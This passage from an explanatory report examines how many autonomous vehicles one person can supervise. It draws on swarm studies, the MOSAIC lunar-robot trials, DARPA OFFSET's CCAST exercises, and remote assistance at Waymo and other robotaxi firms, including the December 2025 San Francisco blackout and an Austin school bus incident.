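Vehicles that coordinate also depend on their links to one another. In OPS-USERS, the MIT simulation, they divide tasks by exchanging bids. Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, delayed the messages between vehicles and compared a network in which every vehicle could reach every other with two sparser networks. The study used a computer model of an average operator because testing so many combinations on people would have been impractical.

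Good communication gave a small advantage in searching, but search performance did not keep falling as the links got worse. Tracking and destroying targets got worse as delays grew, especially in the sparser networks. This is probably because unsearched ground stays where it is, so old information about it is still useful, while a moving target has left its last reported position by the time a late message arrives. A team looking for an injured walker could therefore tolerate worse links than one following a walker who is confused and still moving.

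Southern also found no evidence that the operator could make up for poor links by replanning more often. A new plan based on old positions may be no better than the plan it replaces. The simulated operator's results matched those of the people whose data Southern used to build it, but those people might have behaved differently if links were failing. The people in the Brigham Young maze, for instance, changed their whole approach when they became overloaded.

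In a swarm, a large group whose members adjust their movements to their neighbours, replanning too often can do harm even when every message arrives. Walker and colleagues used the term *neglect benevolence* for the idea that a swarm may do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* explains that the swarm needs time to stabilise before another instruction. It suggests judging readiness by the time since the last command, how accurately the members are heading in the intended direction, and how well they are keeping together.

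Suppose a turn leaves the drones in a swarm with headings that differ by 80 degrees, and the difference halves every five seconds. After 20 seconds it is down to 5 degrees. If the coordinator orders another turn after five seconds, the headings still differ by 40 degrees and the swarm may split up. A steady delay makes this mistake more likely. If the screen shows where the drones were ten seconds ago, the swarm seems not to have responded, and the natural reaction is to send the order again.

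This complicates neglect time, which assumes that a vehicle's performance gets worse the longer the operator stays away. A swarm's performance may improve first. *Controlling the Swarm* (2026) reports a simulation with no human operator and delays of up to a quarter of a second between members. With too little time to complete a manoeuvre, the swarm failed to match speeds and close up its formation. A controller that commanded the swarm's leaders only 71 percent of the time succeeded in 57 of 60 trials, compared with 55 for one that commanded them constantly. The difference is too small to show that less control was better, but the swarm didn't need constant commands.

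### MOSAIC: autonomous unless the operator steps in

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system that applies several of these lessons and is designed for teams of robots prospecting on the Moon. The robots work at the highest practicable level of autonomy, and the operator can lower the level for one robot or the whole team at any time.

| Level | What the operator does | What the robots do |
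|---|---|---|
| Mission | Sets objectives and priorities | Choose objectives, share their plans and carry them out |
| Task | Sends one robot to a place, or starts a particular behaviour | Carry out that task |
| Driver | Steers the robot or its arm directly | Follow the controls, with protection against collisions at most |

Each objective, such as a rock to measure, is a point on a shared map. A robot scores every available point by how well it can do the job, how far away the point is and how much battery the trip would use. It then plans several points ahead and skips any point for which another robot has registered a higher score.

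Scores shrink by a fixed factor with each step in a robot's plan, so a robot can't keep others away from a point it won't reach for some time. With a factor of 0.8, a point worth 10 to a robot counts for 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 if it comes third in the plan. Another robot that could go there next for a score of 7 would take the point.

The researchers tested the system for 40 minutes in a snowy Swiss quarry. Water had damaged one of their five robots before the final run. That robot was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark points of interest by hand. The other four robots and their supervisors identified 18 of 32 targets and completed 14 of the 17 measurement tasks they attempted.

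Oberacker and colleagues report an "autonomy ratio" of 86 percent, which is the time the robots worked or planned independently, divided by that time plus the time the operator spent steering and troubleshooting. The robots' independent time was about six times the operator's time, which would suggest, under the fan-out formula, that one person could manage seven robots. Yet with four robots the operator was busy 78 percent of the time, above the 70 percent at which earlier studies found that performance suffered.

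The ratio leaves out monitoring, which took up 27 percent of the operator's time, and counts a robot that is planning its next move as working independently. A robot that needs little attention can also get little done. Excluding one robot whose activity the software recorded incorrectly, the robots spent 38 percent of the mission idle or between tasks.

Scientists at a second station also helped the single operator by choosing the exact spots to measure. The operator then adjusted the position of the robot's arm. Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a person dedicated to steering, because precise manual work makes it hard to keep track of the other robots.

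They also found that guaranteeing the delivery of every message over the wireless link caused long delays, although they couldn't establish exactly why. They now recommend not resending most lost messages. That makes sense for a camera picture that a newer one will soon replace, but scientific measurements have to arrive eventually, so the robots sent those separately and retried if a transfer failed.

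MOSAIC is less prepared than NeBula for a long loss of contact. Its robots claim each new objective from a central list at mission control, which they can't reach when the link is down. The quarry site was only about 60 by 40 metres, so this was unlikely to cause trouble there. Oberacker and colleagues plan to let the robots manage the list among themselves during blackouts. They also hope to run about ten robots with two or three operators, which is three to five robots per person, much the same as in the quarry.

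## Groups that form and dissolve: one commander and a swarm in the DARPA OFFSET exercises

Four robots in the Swiss quarry kept their operator busy for most of the mission. In November 2021, single operators at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, commanded as many as 90 drones and ground robots. This was possible largely because they gave most of their orders to groups of vehicles that formed for a task and broke up when it was done.

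The exercise was the last in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme to develop swarms of up to 250 small vehicles that could work among buildings. Two teams built complete systems. Raytheon BBN led one, CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), with Oregon State University and the firm SIFT, and Northrop Grumman led the other. CCAST used cheap vehicles, costing $750 to $3,900 each.

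### How a shared task makes a group

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how CCAST worked. The "swarm commander" stood in a room out of sight of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander gave orders by calling *tactics*, which are plays in the sense of Miller's playbook, such as surveying a building or exploring its interior. A program called the dispatcher turned each tactic into instructions for particular vehicles. The commander could choose the vehicles in three ways:

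- name them one by one;
- give a label, so that every vehicle with that label took on the tactic;
- leave the choice to the dispatcher, which picked the nearest unassigned vehicles with the right equipment.

Vehicles that shared a tactic counted as a group, so nobody had to create the group as a separate step. The headset showed them in the same colour, and the commander could manage their tactic through a single symbol. A group could include different models of drone, because for a survey only the camera's direction mattered.

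Choosing the nearest suitable vehicle is quick but ignores what may be needed next. Suppose drone 1 has both a heat-sensing camera and an ordinary one, and drone 2 has only an ordinary one. If the mountain rescue coordinator asks for pictures of a hut and drone 1 is slightly closer, drone 1 goes. A minute later, the coordinator asks for a heat search of the wood, and no suitable drone is available.

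### One building survey from start to finish

The building survey was the main tactic for gathering information at the start of a mission. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain how it worked:

1. The commander points at a building on the model and calls a survey.
2. The dispatcher picks four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
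3. The five drones take off and climb to randomly assigned heights between 25 and 50 metres. Each plans its own route. A drone that can't find a clear route hovers and keeps trying.
4. They fly over the rooftops and then descend, sometimes to within five metres of the ground. They look for printed tags that stand in for things such as doorways, explosives and enemy fighters. The tags they find appear as icons on the commander's model.
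5. Each drone that finishes flies back to the spot it took off from. When the survey is complete, its symbol disappears from the model, and the dispatcher can put the drones into different groups.

A group's drones can change during a task because their batteries last only 10 to 20 minutes. If the task needs a drone there all the time, the one running low requests a replacement and stays until it arrives. If the task can pause, the drone hands it back to the dispatcher and leaves, and another drone flies out to continue. In a mountain search, a drone relaying radio messages over a ridge would wait for its replacement, while one photographing a hillside could leave at once. The commander doesn't have to do anything in either case, but a person in the launch area has to change the battery.

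Groups could also lose members to the enemy. A tag representing a bomb or a fighter could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to abandon its task. Neutralised drones flew home. If the swarm had found a "medic", neutralised ground robots drove to it to be revived.

### Counting orders instead of vehicles

Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built the Northrop Grumman swarm, explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) why group orders save so much work. If robots work independently and each needs its own orders, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. It grows faster than that if the operator has to coordinate them by hand. For example, someone steering two robots that push on the corners of a box has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. But if one order covers many robots, the effort can stay almost the same as the group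 gets larger.

Suppose each order takes 20 seconds, and a commander wants 60 drones to survey 12 buildings. Ordering the drones one at a time takes 20 minutes, by which time the first ones need new batteries. Ordering one survey per building takes four minutes. In the fan-out formula, the five drones in each group share one interaction time. CCAST could reduce the work further with a mission plan, a set of tactics prepared in advance that the commander released in stages by pressing virtual buttons.

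The time spent on problems with individual drones doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose one drone in ten has a problem that takes the commander 40 seconds to fix. With 60 drones, that adds another four minutes. If the commander sends ten drones to each building instead of five, giving the orders still takes four minutes, but fixing the problems takes eight. The workload therefore doesn't have to rise with every extra vehicle, as long as most vehicles can handle their own problems. Adams made a similar point in an interview, Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* She expected one person to manage more vehicles if they could recover from unexpected events and needed attention less than once every ten minutes.

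An order to a group can also cause problems for individual drones. When dozens take off at once from a small area, they block one another's routes, and the positions they get from satellites may be wrong by up to five metres. A blocked drone hovers, which uses more power than flying to its destination, so it may have to return before it has done anything useful. Brown and Adams note that sending replacements can then add to the congestion.

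The commander also knows less about individual vehicles. A commander who orders a survey knows which building the group is looking at, but not necessarily which five drones are in the group or which has a weak battery. In CCAST, pointing at a vehicle brought up a symbol showing its battery level, equipment, radio contact and current task. That is enough for checking one drone, but it is a slow way to find out what has happened to 40.

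### Twelve shifts at Fort Campbell

The final exercise took place in a training town of 43 buildings. CCAST's fleet had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, and the team could add simulated vehicles that took the same orders. Two commanders, here called A and B, took turns.

Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload during twelve shifts with body sensors and software like SAHRTA's, plus a noise meter. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, which is 3.1 percent, although the paper gives 3.2.

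Rain forced the team to hold four of the twelve shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. These are the other eight:

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Physical vehicles | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | B | 55 | 3.3% |
| 13th | A | 74 | 2.2% |
| 14th | A | 93 | 0.5% |
| 16th | B | 91 | 7.7% |
| 17th, from noon | B | 118 planned, 81 available | 6.1% |
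| 17th, from 2 pm | A | 31 | 0% |
| 18th, morning | B | 27 | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | A and B | 140 | 0% (A only) |

The number of vehicles alone doesn't explain these results. Commander A was overloaded less often with 93 vehicles than with 74. Commander B was overloaded more often in shifts with more vehicles, but B's two worst shifts also had unusual difficulties.

### What overloaded the commanders

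On 16 November, important visitors watched B's shift. The team wanted to launch every vehicle immediately and keep as many as possible moving for the first half hour. A commander would usually wait for blocked vehicles to find their own way out, but B began giving extra orders early to get the swarm moving. More than half of the shift's overload estimates came in the first 35 minutes.

The highest score of the exercise, 70, came while B was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area, and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been neutralised. Later in the shift, B was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while working out how many vehicles were active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries. B had been able to ignore these details earlier by giving orders to groups, but needed them to plan the next move.

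The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes and came the next day, when hardly anything was flying. The radio network kept failing, and B was trying to send orders to simulated vehicles through a faulty system. When the physical drones finally took off in strong winds, some of the older ones began to fall. B couldn't order the rest home until the vehicles' position data came back.

Both commanders found selecting individual vehicles hard work. Commander A reported feeling "red lined" when they had to do it continuously because they couldn't trust the dispatcher's choices. The dispatcher treated physical and simulated vehicles alike, so A once had to pick out only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. On another occasion the position data were at least half a minute late, and A recalled, "We were flying blind."

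Talking with colleagues also added to the workload. Preparing a tactic raised it too, but it dropped once the commander had sent the tactic. According to Adams, releasing a prepared mission plan made no visible difference. The commanders were therefore most likely to struggle when they had to go back to managing individual vehicles or when the equipment failed.

### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

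Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They argue that the commanders completed their missions under difficult conditions and that their workload was normal nearly all the time. Periods of overload lasted only a few minutes, and Adams regards sustained overload as the real danger. The researchers credit the vehicles' autonomy, the mission plans, the high-level tactics and the display design.

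Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) gave a larger figure of up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously, but that was the number the system was designed for. CCAST had only 183 physical vehicles, so a swarm of 250 would have had to include simulated ones.

No shift with a single commander had as many as 100 physical vehicles. The largest count is 93, but the paper's breakdown for that shift, 8 ground robots and 78 drones, adds up to 86. The team planned to use 118 the following Wednesday but had 81 once the network worked. On the visitors' day, B sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes. B's total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and they may not all have been active at once. The simulated vehicles were also easier to supervise because they never got blocked.

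The shift with 140 physical vehicles had two commanders, A and B, who divided the town between them and deployed 110 different vehicles, some of them simulated. A found that sharing the job reduced the workload, but B found that it added work, because B had to warn A about possible conflicts and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary. The researchers recorded workload data only for A.

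The workload scores are also approximate. The software was trained on data from people supervising one simulated aircraft. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so the researchers used a model's average value for visual workload, even though the job was heavily visual. The noise meter often failed, and they filled the gaps with values based on its good readings. Stress probably raised some of the estimates of physical effort. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3 percent.

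Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and practised for several hours a week. During their solo shifts, each was the only person giving orders to the swarm, but colleagues changed batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the dispatcher and relayed messages.

Northrop Grumman's result needs similar qualifications. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 physical vehicles in November 2021, but their team divided the work into five roles, each with about as much responsibility as they found one person could handle. A commander made the plan, an operator turned it into orders for the swarm, and an engineer watched for faults. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate errors or command individual vehicles, the work that overloaded CCAST's commanders.

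Adams and colleagues showed that a practised commander with a support crew can direct roughly 75 to 90 physical vehicles through a long and untidy mission. That is far more than the limits of four to twelve that Cummings and colleagues found in earlier experiments. But Adams and colleagues measured workload more closely than performance, and a commander can have a comfortable workload while several drones hover uselessly over the launch area. The study therefore doesn't establish a fan-out of 100 at a specified standard of performance.

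### Rules for belonging to a team

In CCAST, a vehicle joined a group when it received a task and left when it finished. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) had earlier tried a more formal arrangement, in which joining a team gave a robot duties and determined who could command it.

They demonstrated it on a pier at a naval air station in Florida, where two people and five robots had to find and catch an intruder. One person, the commander, worked from a distance and formed two teams by speaking to the system. A robot led one team. The other person, the lieutenant, led the second team in the field. Software outside the robots' own control programs enforced rules such as these:

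- A robot accepts orders only from its superiors in the chain of command.
- It acknowledges an order unless the person who gave it can see the result directly.
- It tells that person when it has finished, and tells its leader if its condition changes.
- When the mission ends, it returns to base and lets its teammates know.

At one point the lieutenant needed the fifth robot, which was built for narrow spaces but didn't belong to his team. The software rejected his order. He asked the commander, who told the robot to join the lieutenant's team, and after that it accepted his orders. The commander could also make new rules during the mission. For example, he ordered the teams to report when they were in position, and the software then required them to do so.

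Rules like these would have helped CCAST with two of its problems. A ban on launching physical drones while people were in the launch area would have protected the safety crew without A having to select vehicles by hand. When A and B shared the swarm, neither could see the other's tactics until the other had sent them, and they relied on a spoken agreement about who commanded which part of the town. IHMC's software could have rejected orders to the other commander's vehicles.

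Formal membership also has drawbacks. Somebody has to approve each transfer, which is easy with five robots but could take much of a commander's time with 90. If every robot in a large swarm reported the end of every task, the messages would restore the detail that groups are meant to hide. A mixture may work best, with fixed rules about safety and authority and automatic membership for everything else. The pier demonstration didn't test such a mixture. It also used a central directory of team members, which a robot might not be able to reach if its radio link failed.

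### Regrouping while a person watches

Newer planning software can regroup a fleet while the robots work. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 robots of three types that delivered goods, searched areas and caught moving targets. The operator could add or cancel a mission, change its priority or deadline, or assign particular robots to it. The software then decided how many teams to form, what each team needed and which robots should join.

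HECTOR searches for a new arrangement when the robots have finished more than half of their planned tasks, when the operator changes something, or when a team can't carry out its plan. It doesn't interrupt a task already under way. It plans only a limited number of tasks ahead, because longer plans soon go out of date and can make assignments switch back and forth. If the operator's requests contradict one another, it identifies the conflict and prompts for a change.

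Robots chasing moving targets can also change groups by themselves. A robot in group A moves to group B if

max(cost of A without it, cost of B with it) < max(current cost of A, current cost of B).

The cost depends on how far the robots are from their target and how fast everything is moving. Suppose the cost is the time needed to catch the target, and group A needs 40 seconds while group B needs 90. If moving one robot from A to B would change these times to 55 and 60, the slower group would finish 30 seconds sooner, so the robot moves. If its departure would leave A needing 95 seconds, more than B needs now, it stays. In one simulation, robots swapped targets during the chase, and two of them teamed up after another target had been caught.

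This works well for a fast chase, but an operator who looks away for ten seconds might find that the groups have changed. The main demonstration lasted only three minutes, too short to show whether someone could keep track of such changes over a shift of several hours.

Groups can also split unintentionally. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes an experiment in which people guided a swarm through a robot that worked like a sheepdog. They did better when they could order whole manoeuvres than when they steered the robot by hand. Participants suggested an option to override a manoeuvre with direct steering, which would help if part of the swarm broke away. The software excluded splinter groups of one or two when calculating the swarm's centre. This keeps a few stragglers from disrupting an order to the rest, but somebody still has to notice and retrieve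 them.

A change in the size of a group may affect the person watching it even after the change. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones flying together, and changed the number of drones between clips. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

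When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to report a higher workload than when they had seen the same number twice in a row. When it rose slightly, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. Both patterns disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, although large increases made people less accurate. A coordinator who sends two of twelve drones home to recharge may therefore feel little immediate relief.

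Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles a few at a time and removing them in larger batches. Adding them gradually seems sensible, since participants described sudden large increases as stressful. The case for removing them in batches is weaker, because the differences in workload were modest and watching a short clip is much easier than running a mission. Sending eight drones home together could also leave part of the search area uncovered and crowd the landing site.

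## Driverless taxis that ask for help: remote assistance at Waymo and its competitors

People who support driverless taxis mostly wait for a car to request help, respond, and then take a request from a different car, whereas the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell chose what their vehicles did next. In this arrangement, called *remote assistance*, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while the onboard software drives. It differs from *remote driving*, in which the distant person steers and brakes.

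In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff worked, and he later published their letters. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, gives the fullest account of a single request. According to Waymo's letter, it goes like this:

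1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, and sends a question. It may do so even when it could confidently carry on without an answer.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent with training for that type of request. Some agents only check whether a car is empty or clean, while others suggest paths around obstacles.
3. The car stays in control while it waits. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question itself before the agent answers.
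4. Otherwise, the agent answers or suggests a path. On average, the whole exchange takes seconds.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors show, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The agent returns to a shared pool and waits for a request from any car.

Remote assistance of this kind reverses the roles in management by consent, since the person makes a proposal and the machine decides whether to accept it. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder has no level for this, because on the ladder the computer makes the suggestions.

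### Advising a car or driving it

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. According to Tesla's letter, they can advise a car, change its path, or nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it, but they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Remote driving lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

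Waymo has a much narrower tool. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Remote driving can rescue a car when advice fails, but it takes one person's full attention for as long as it lasts. It is also more sensitive to delay, since a car at 10 mph moves more than two metres during a signal's half-second round trip.

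The help that cars need also changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 percent of remote interactions at Motional, another robotaxi company, involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share was about 6 percent, because the cars had gotten better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. These percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

### Why 43 cars per agent is not a fan-out

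Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. That makes about 43 cars per agent, well above the limits that Cummings and colleagues found.

The service has since grown, from over 400,000 rides a week in February to more than half a million by November (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). By then, Waymo had 13 operating areas in the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Without a newer count of agents, the ratio for late 2026 is unknown.

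Fan-out, the number of cars one agent can handle, depends on how long a car can drive without help (neglect time) and how long an agent takes to help it (interaction time), so even an up-to-date ratio of cars to agents would not measure it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

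With the same ratio, an agent could have almost nothing to do or be unable to keep up. The rates below are invented, and each answer is assumed to take 30 seconds.

| How often each car asks | Work for one agent with 43 cars |
|---|---|
| Once every ten hours | 2 minutes an hour |
| Twice an hour | 43 minutes an hour |
| Three times an hour | 64 minutes an hour, which is impossible |

The 3,000 cars also include some that are parked or charging, and the 70 agents include specialists who deal with collisions and arrange towing. The agents all share one pool of requests, so none is assigned a fixed set of 43 cars.

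Waymo calls the request rate a trade secret and argues that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions themselves. That objection is fair, but Waymo also doesn't publish how many requests its agents answer or how long they spend on them, and those figures would avoid the problem.

### When every car asks at once

A shared pool of agents works well if cars need help at different times. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 3,000 cars each request help twice an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. Each hour's 6,000 requests take 50 hours of work, so on average 50 agents are busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents will usually stay between about 36 and 64. With 70 agents on duty, fewer than one request in a hundred would have to wait.

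Trouble in a single city could triple the number of requests. If 800 cars start asking for help 17 times an hour while the other 2,200 still ask twice, the total rises from 6,000 requests an hour to 18,000. The company would need 150 agents to answer them all, since 70 agents can answer only 8,400 an hour.

A queue then forms. If every car stops until it gets an answer, the queue eventually levels off, because waiting cars send no new requests. With these numbers, that happens when an answer takes about six and a half minutes. Each of the 800 cars then drives for three and a half minutes between requests and waits six and a half for each answer, so more than 500 are stopped at any moment. Cars in other cities also wait six and a half minutes, because they share the same agents.

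On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer, an arrangement known as management by consent.

In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives a timeline:

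- From noon, the cars met dark traffic lights and got through them without notable problems.
- At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual number, and answers began to take longer.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars. Waymo had at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

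Waymo counted 1,593 stops, and some cars stopped more than once, though SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and the general gridlock, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

According to SFCTA, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The staff on Waymo's hotline for first responders were overloaded too. City workers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

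### Waymo's remedy

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. It attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests that created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

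Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city officials that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

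This is adjustable autonomy for a whole fleet. One instruction from Waymo's staff can replace thousands of separate approvals, much as a swarm commander gives one order to a group instead of directing each member. Changing the fleet's behavior this way is also cheaper than keeping enough staff for the worst day. In the invented example, a company that always kept 150 agents on duty would have two thirds of them idle in normal conditions.

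But the change removes a safety check when the streets are unusually chaotic. How much that matters depends on how often agents told a car not to go. If they almost always confirmed the car's own judgment, the check mostly caused delay, but if they stopped one car in 50 from pulling out at the wrong moment, dropping it could be dangerous. Waymo has not said which is closer to the truth.

### Cars managed one at a time

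Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, Fortune reported. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. According to Waymo's timeline, the company suspended it almost an hour after requests surged.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspected that the way requests for help were queued had made the jams worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require helping particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats every car as independent. He argued that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause even longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

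Suppose five cars are waiting in line at a dark junction, and agents answer requests in the order they receive them. If the front car sent its request last, the first four answers don't help, because the cars that get them are stuck behind it. Answering the front car first would get the line moving at once. An agent who has looked at the junction could also give all five cars the same information, so that four colleagues don't have to look at it again.

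Smith was partly speculating, since he wrote most of his criticism before Waymo had explained the backlog. He also raised the possibility that agents answered but the cars rejected every suggestion. Waymo didn't mention such rejections in its explanation. But its later actions fit his point about queues, because it told a hearing in March 2026 that it had created a form of triage for urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

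As in the Electric Elves office, the harm came from waiting too long for a person to answer. Waymo's cars could pull over if they lost contact with the agents, but at a dark traffic light they were still connected and the answer came late.

### How much delay is too much?

Markey's office asked the companies how long messages take to travel between a car and its remote staff. The figures below are one-way times in milliseconds.

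| Company | Usual delay | Longest delay given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | None |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | None |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | None |
| Zoox | None | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | None | None |

The senator's report argues for limits. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Each company in effect sets its own standard. The report objects in particular to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, whose messages take two thirds longer than those from its US centres.

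The companies reply that delay matters less for remote advice than for remote driving. The car does its own braking and swerving, so nobody has to answer in time to prevent a collision. Zoox says its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with their surroundings or created a danger. Aurora's trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Markey's office counters that this assumes the vehicle can always find a safe place to stop without help.

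The companies have the better argument about transmission delay. An extra 100 ms to reach agents in the Philippines makes little difference when an agent needs several seconds to look at a picture and respond. A 300 ms limit on transmission delay would not have prevented the San Francisco backlog, since messages could have arrived within the limit and still sat in a queue for minutes until an agent was free.

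But advice can still go out of date. A road that was clear when the agent looked may have a pedestrian in it five seconds later, and the car then has to detect the change. A limit on the time between question and answer would deal with both problems if it covered the slowest answers as well as the average. If 99 answers take five seconds and one takes ten minutes, the average is 11 seconds, so a company could truthfully describe its average response time as "a matter of seconds" despite the ten-minute answer.

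### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that, by the school district's count, Waymo's cars had failed to slow or stop properly for school buses in Austin about two dozen times by January 2026. None of the cars hit anyone, and Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

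The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has described one of these incidents in detail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence of events for the morning of 12 January:

1. A bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.
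3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed while it waited.
4. An agent in Michigan answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

There was no crash. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

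In the report, the senator uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. He also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff was not the cause, and the NTSB has not reported any problem with the connection.

A car's ability to reject advice is most useful when its sensors clearly contradict the person, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. It offers much less protection when the car requests help because its software is uncertain. Suppose the software estimates a 60 percent chance that a bus is loading children, and agents answer correctly 95 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, the bus is loading in 60, and agents wrongly answer "no" in 3 of them. In the other 40, agents correctly answer "no" 38 times. A "no" therefore lowers the chance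 that the bus is loading from 60 percent to 3 in 41, or about 7 percent.

Software that acts on the more likely possibility would then drive on. But if passing a loading school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting a little longer, even a 1 percent chance is too high, and the car should stay where it is. It could also ask a second agent. Another "no" would reduce the chance to about 0.4 percent if the two agents make mistakes independently, but they may not if both are looking at the same unclear picture.

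The Waymo car had done the right thing before it asked for help, and the remote agent's answer made its behaviour worse. A machine can give too much weight to a person's answer, though researchers usually worry about people relying too heavily on automation. Designers therefore need to know how often remote agents get each type of question wrong and how much harm each type of mistake could do.

### New rules for remote staff

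Soon after the power cut, Missy Cummings, who led the MIT experiments on automated planners, said it showed that remote operations need to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey asked the federal car safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office promised a bill setting standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long messages may take and what companies must report.

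California has gone further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on 28 April 2026, in what the state Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) calls the most significant revision since 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists these changes:

- Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet standards for qualifications, permits and training.
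- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.
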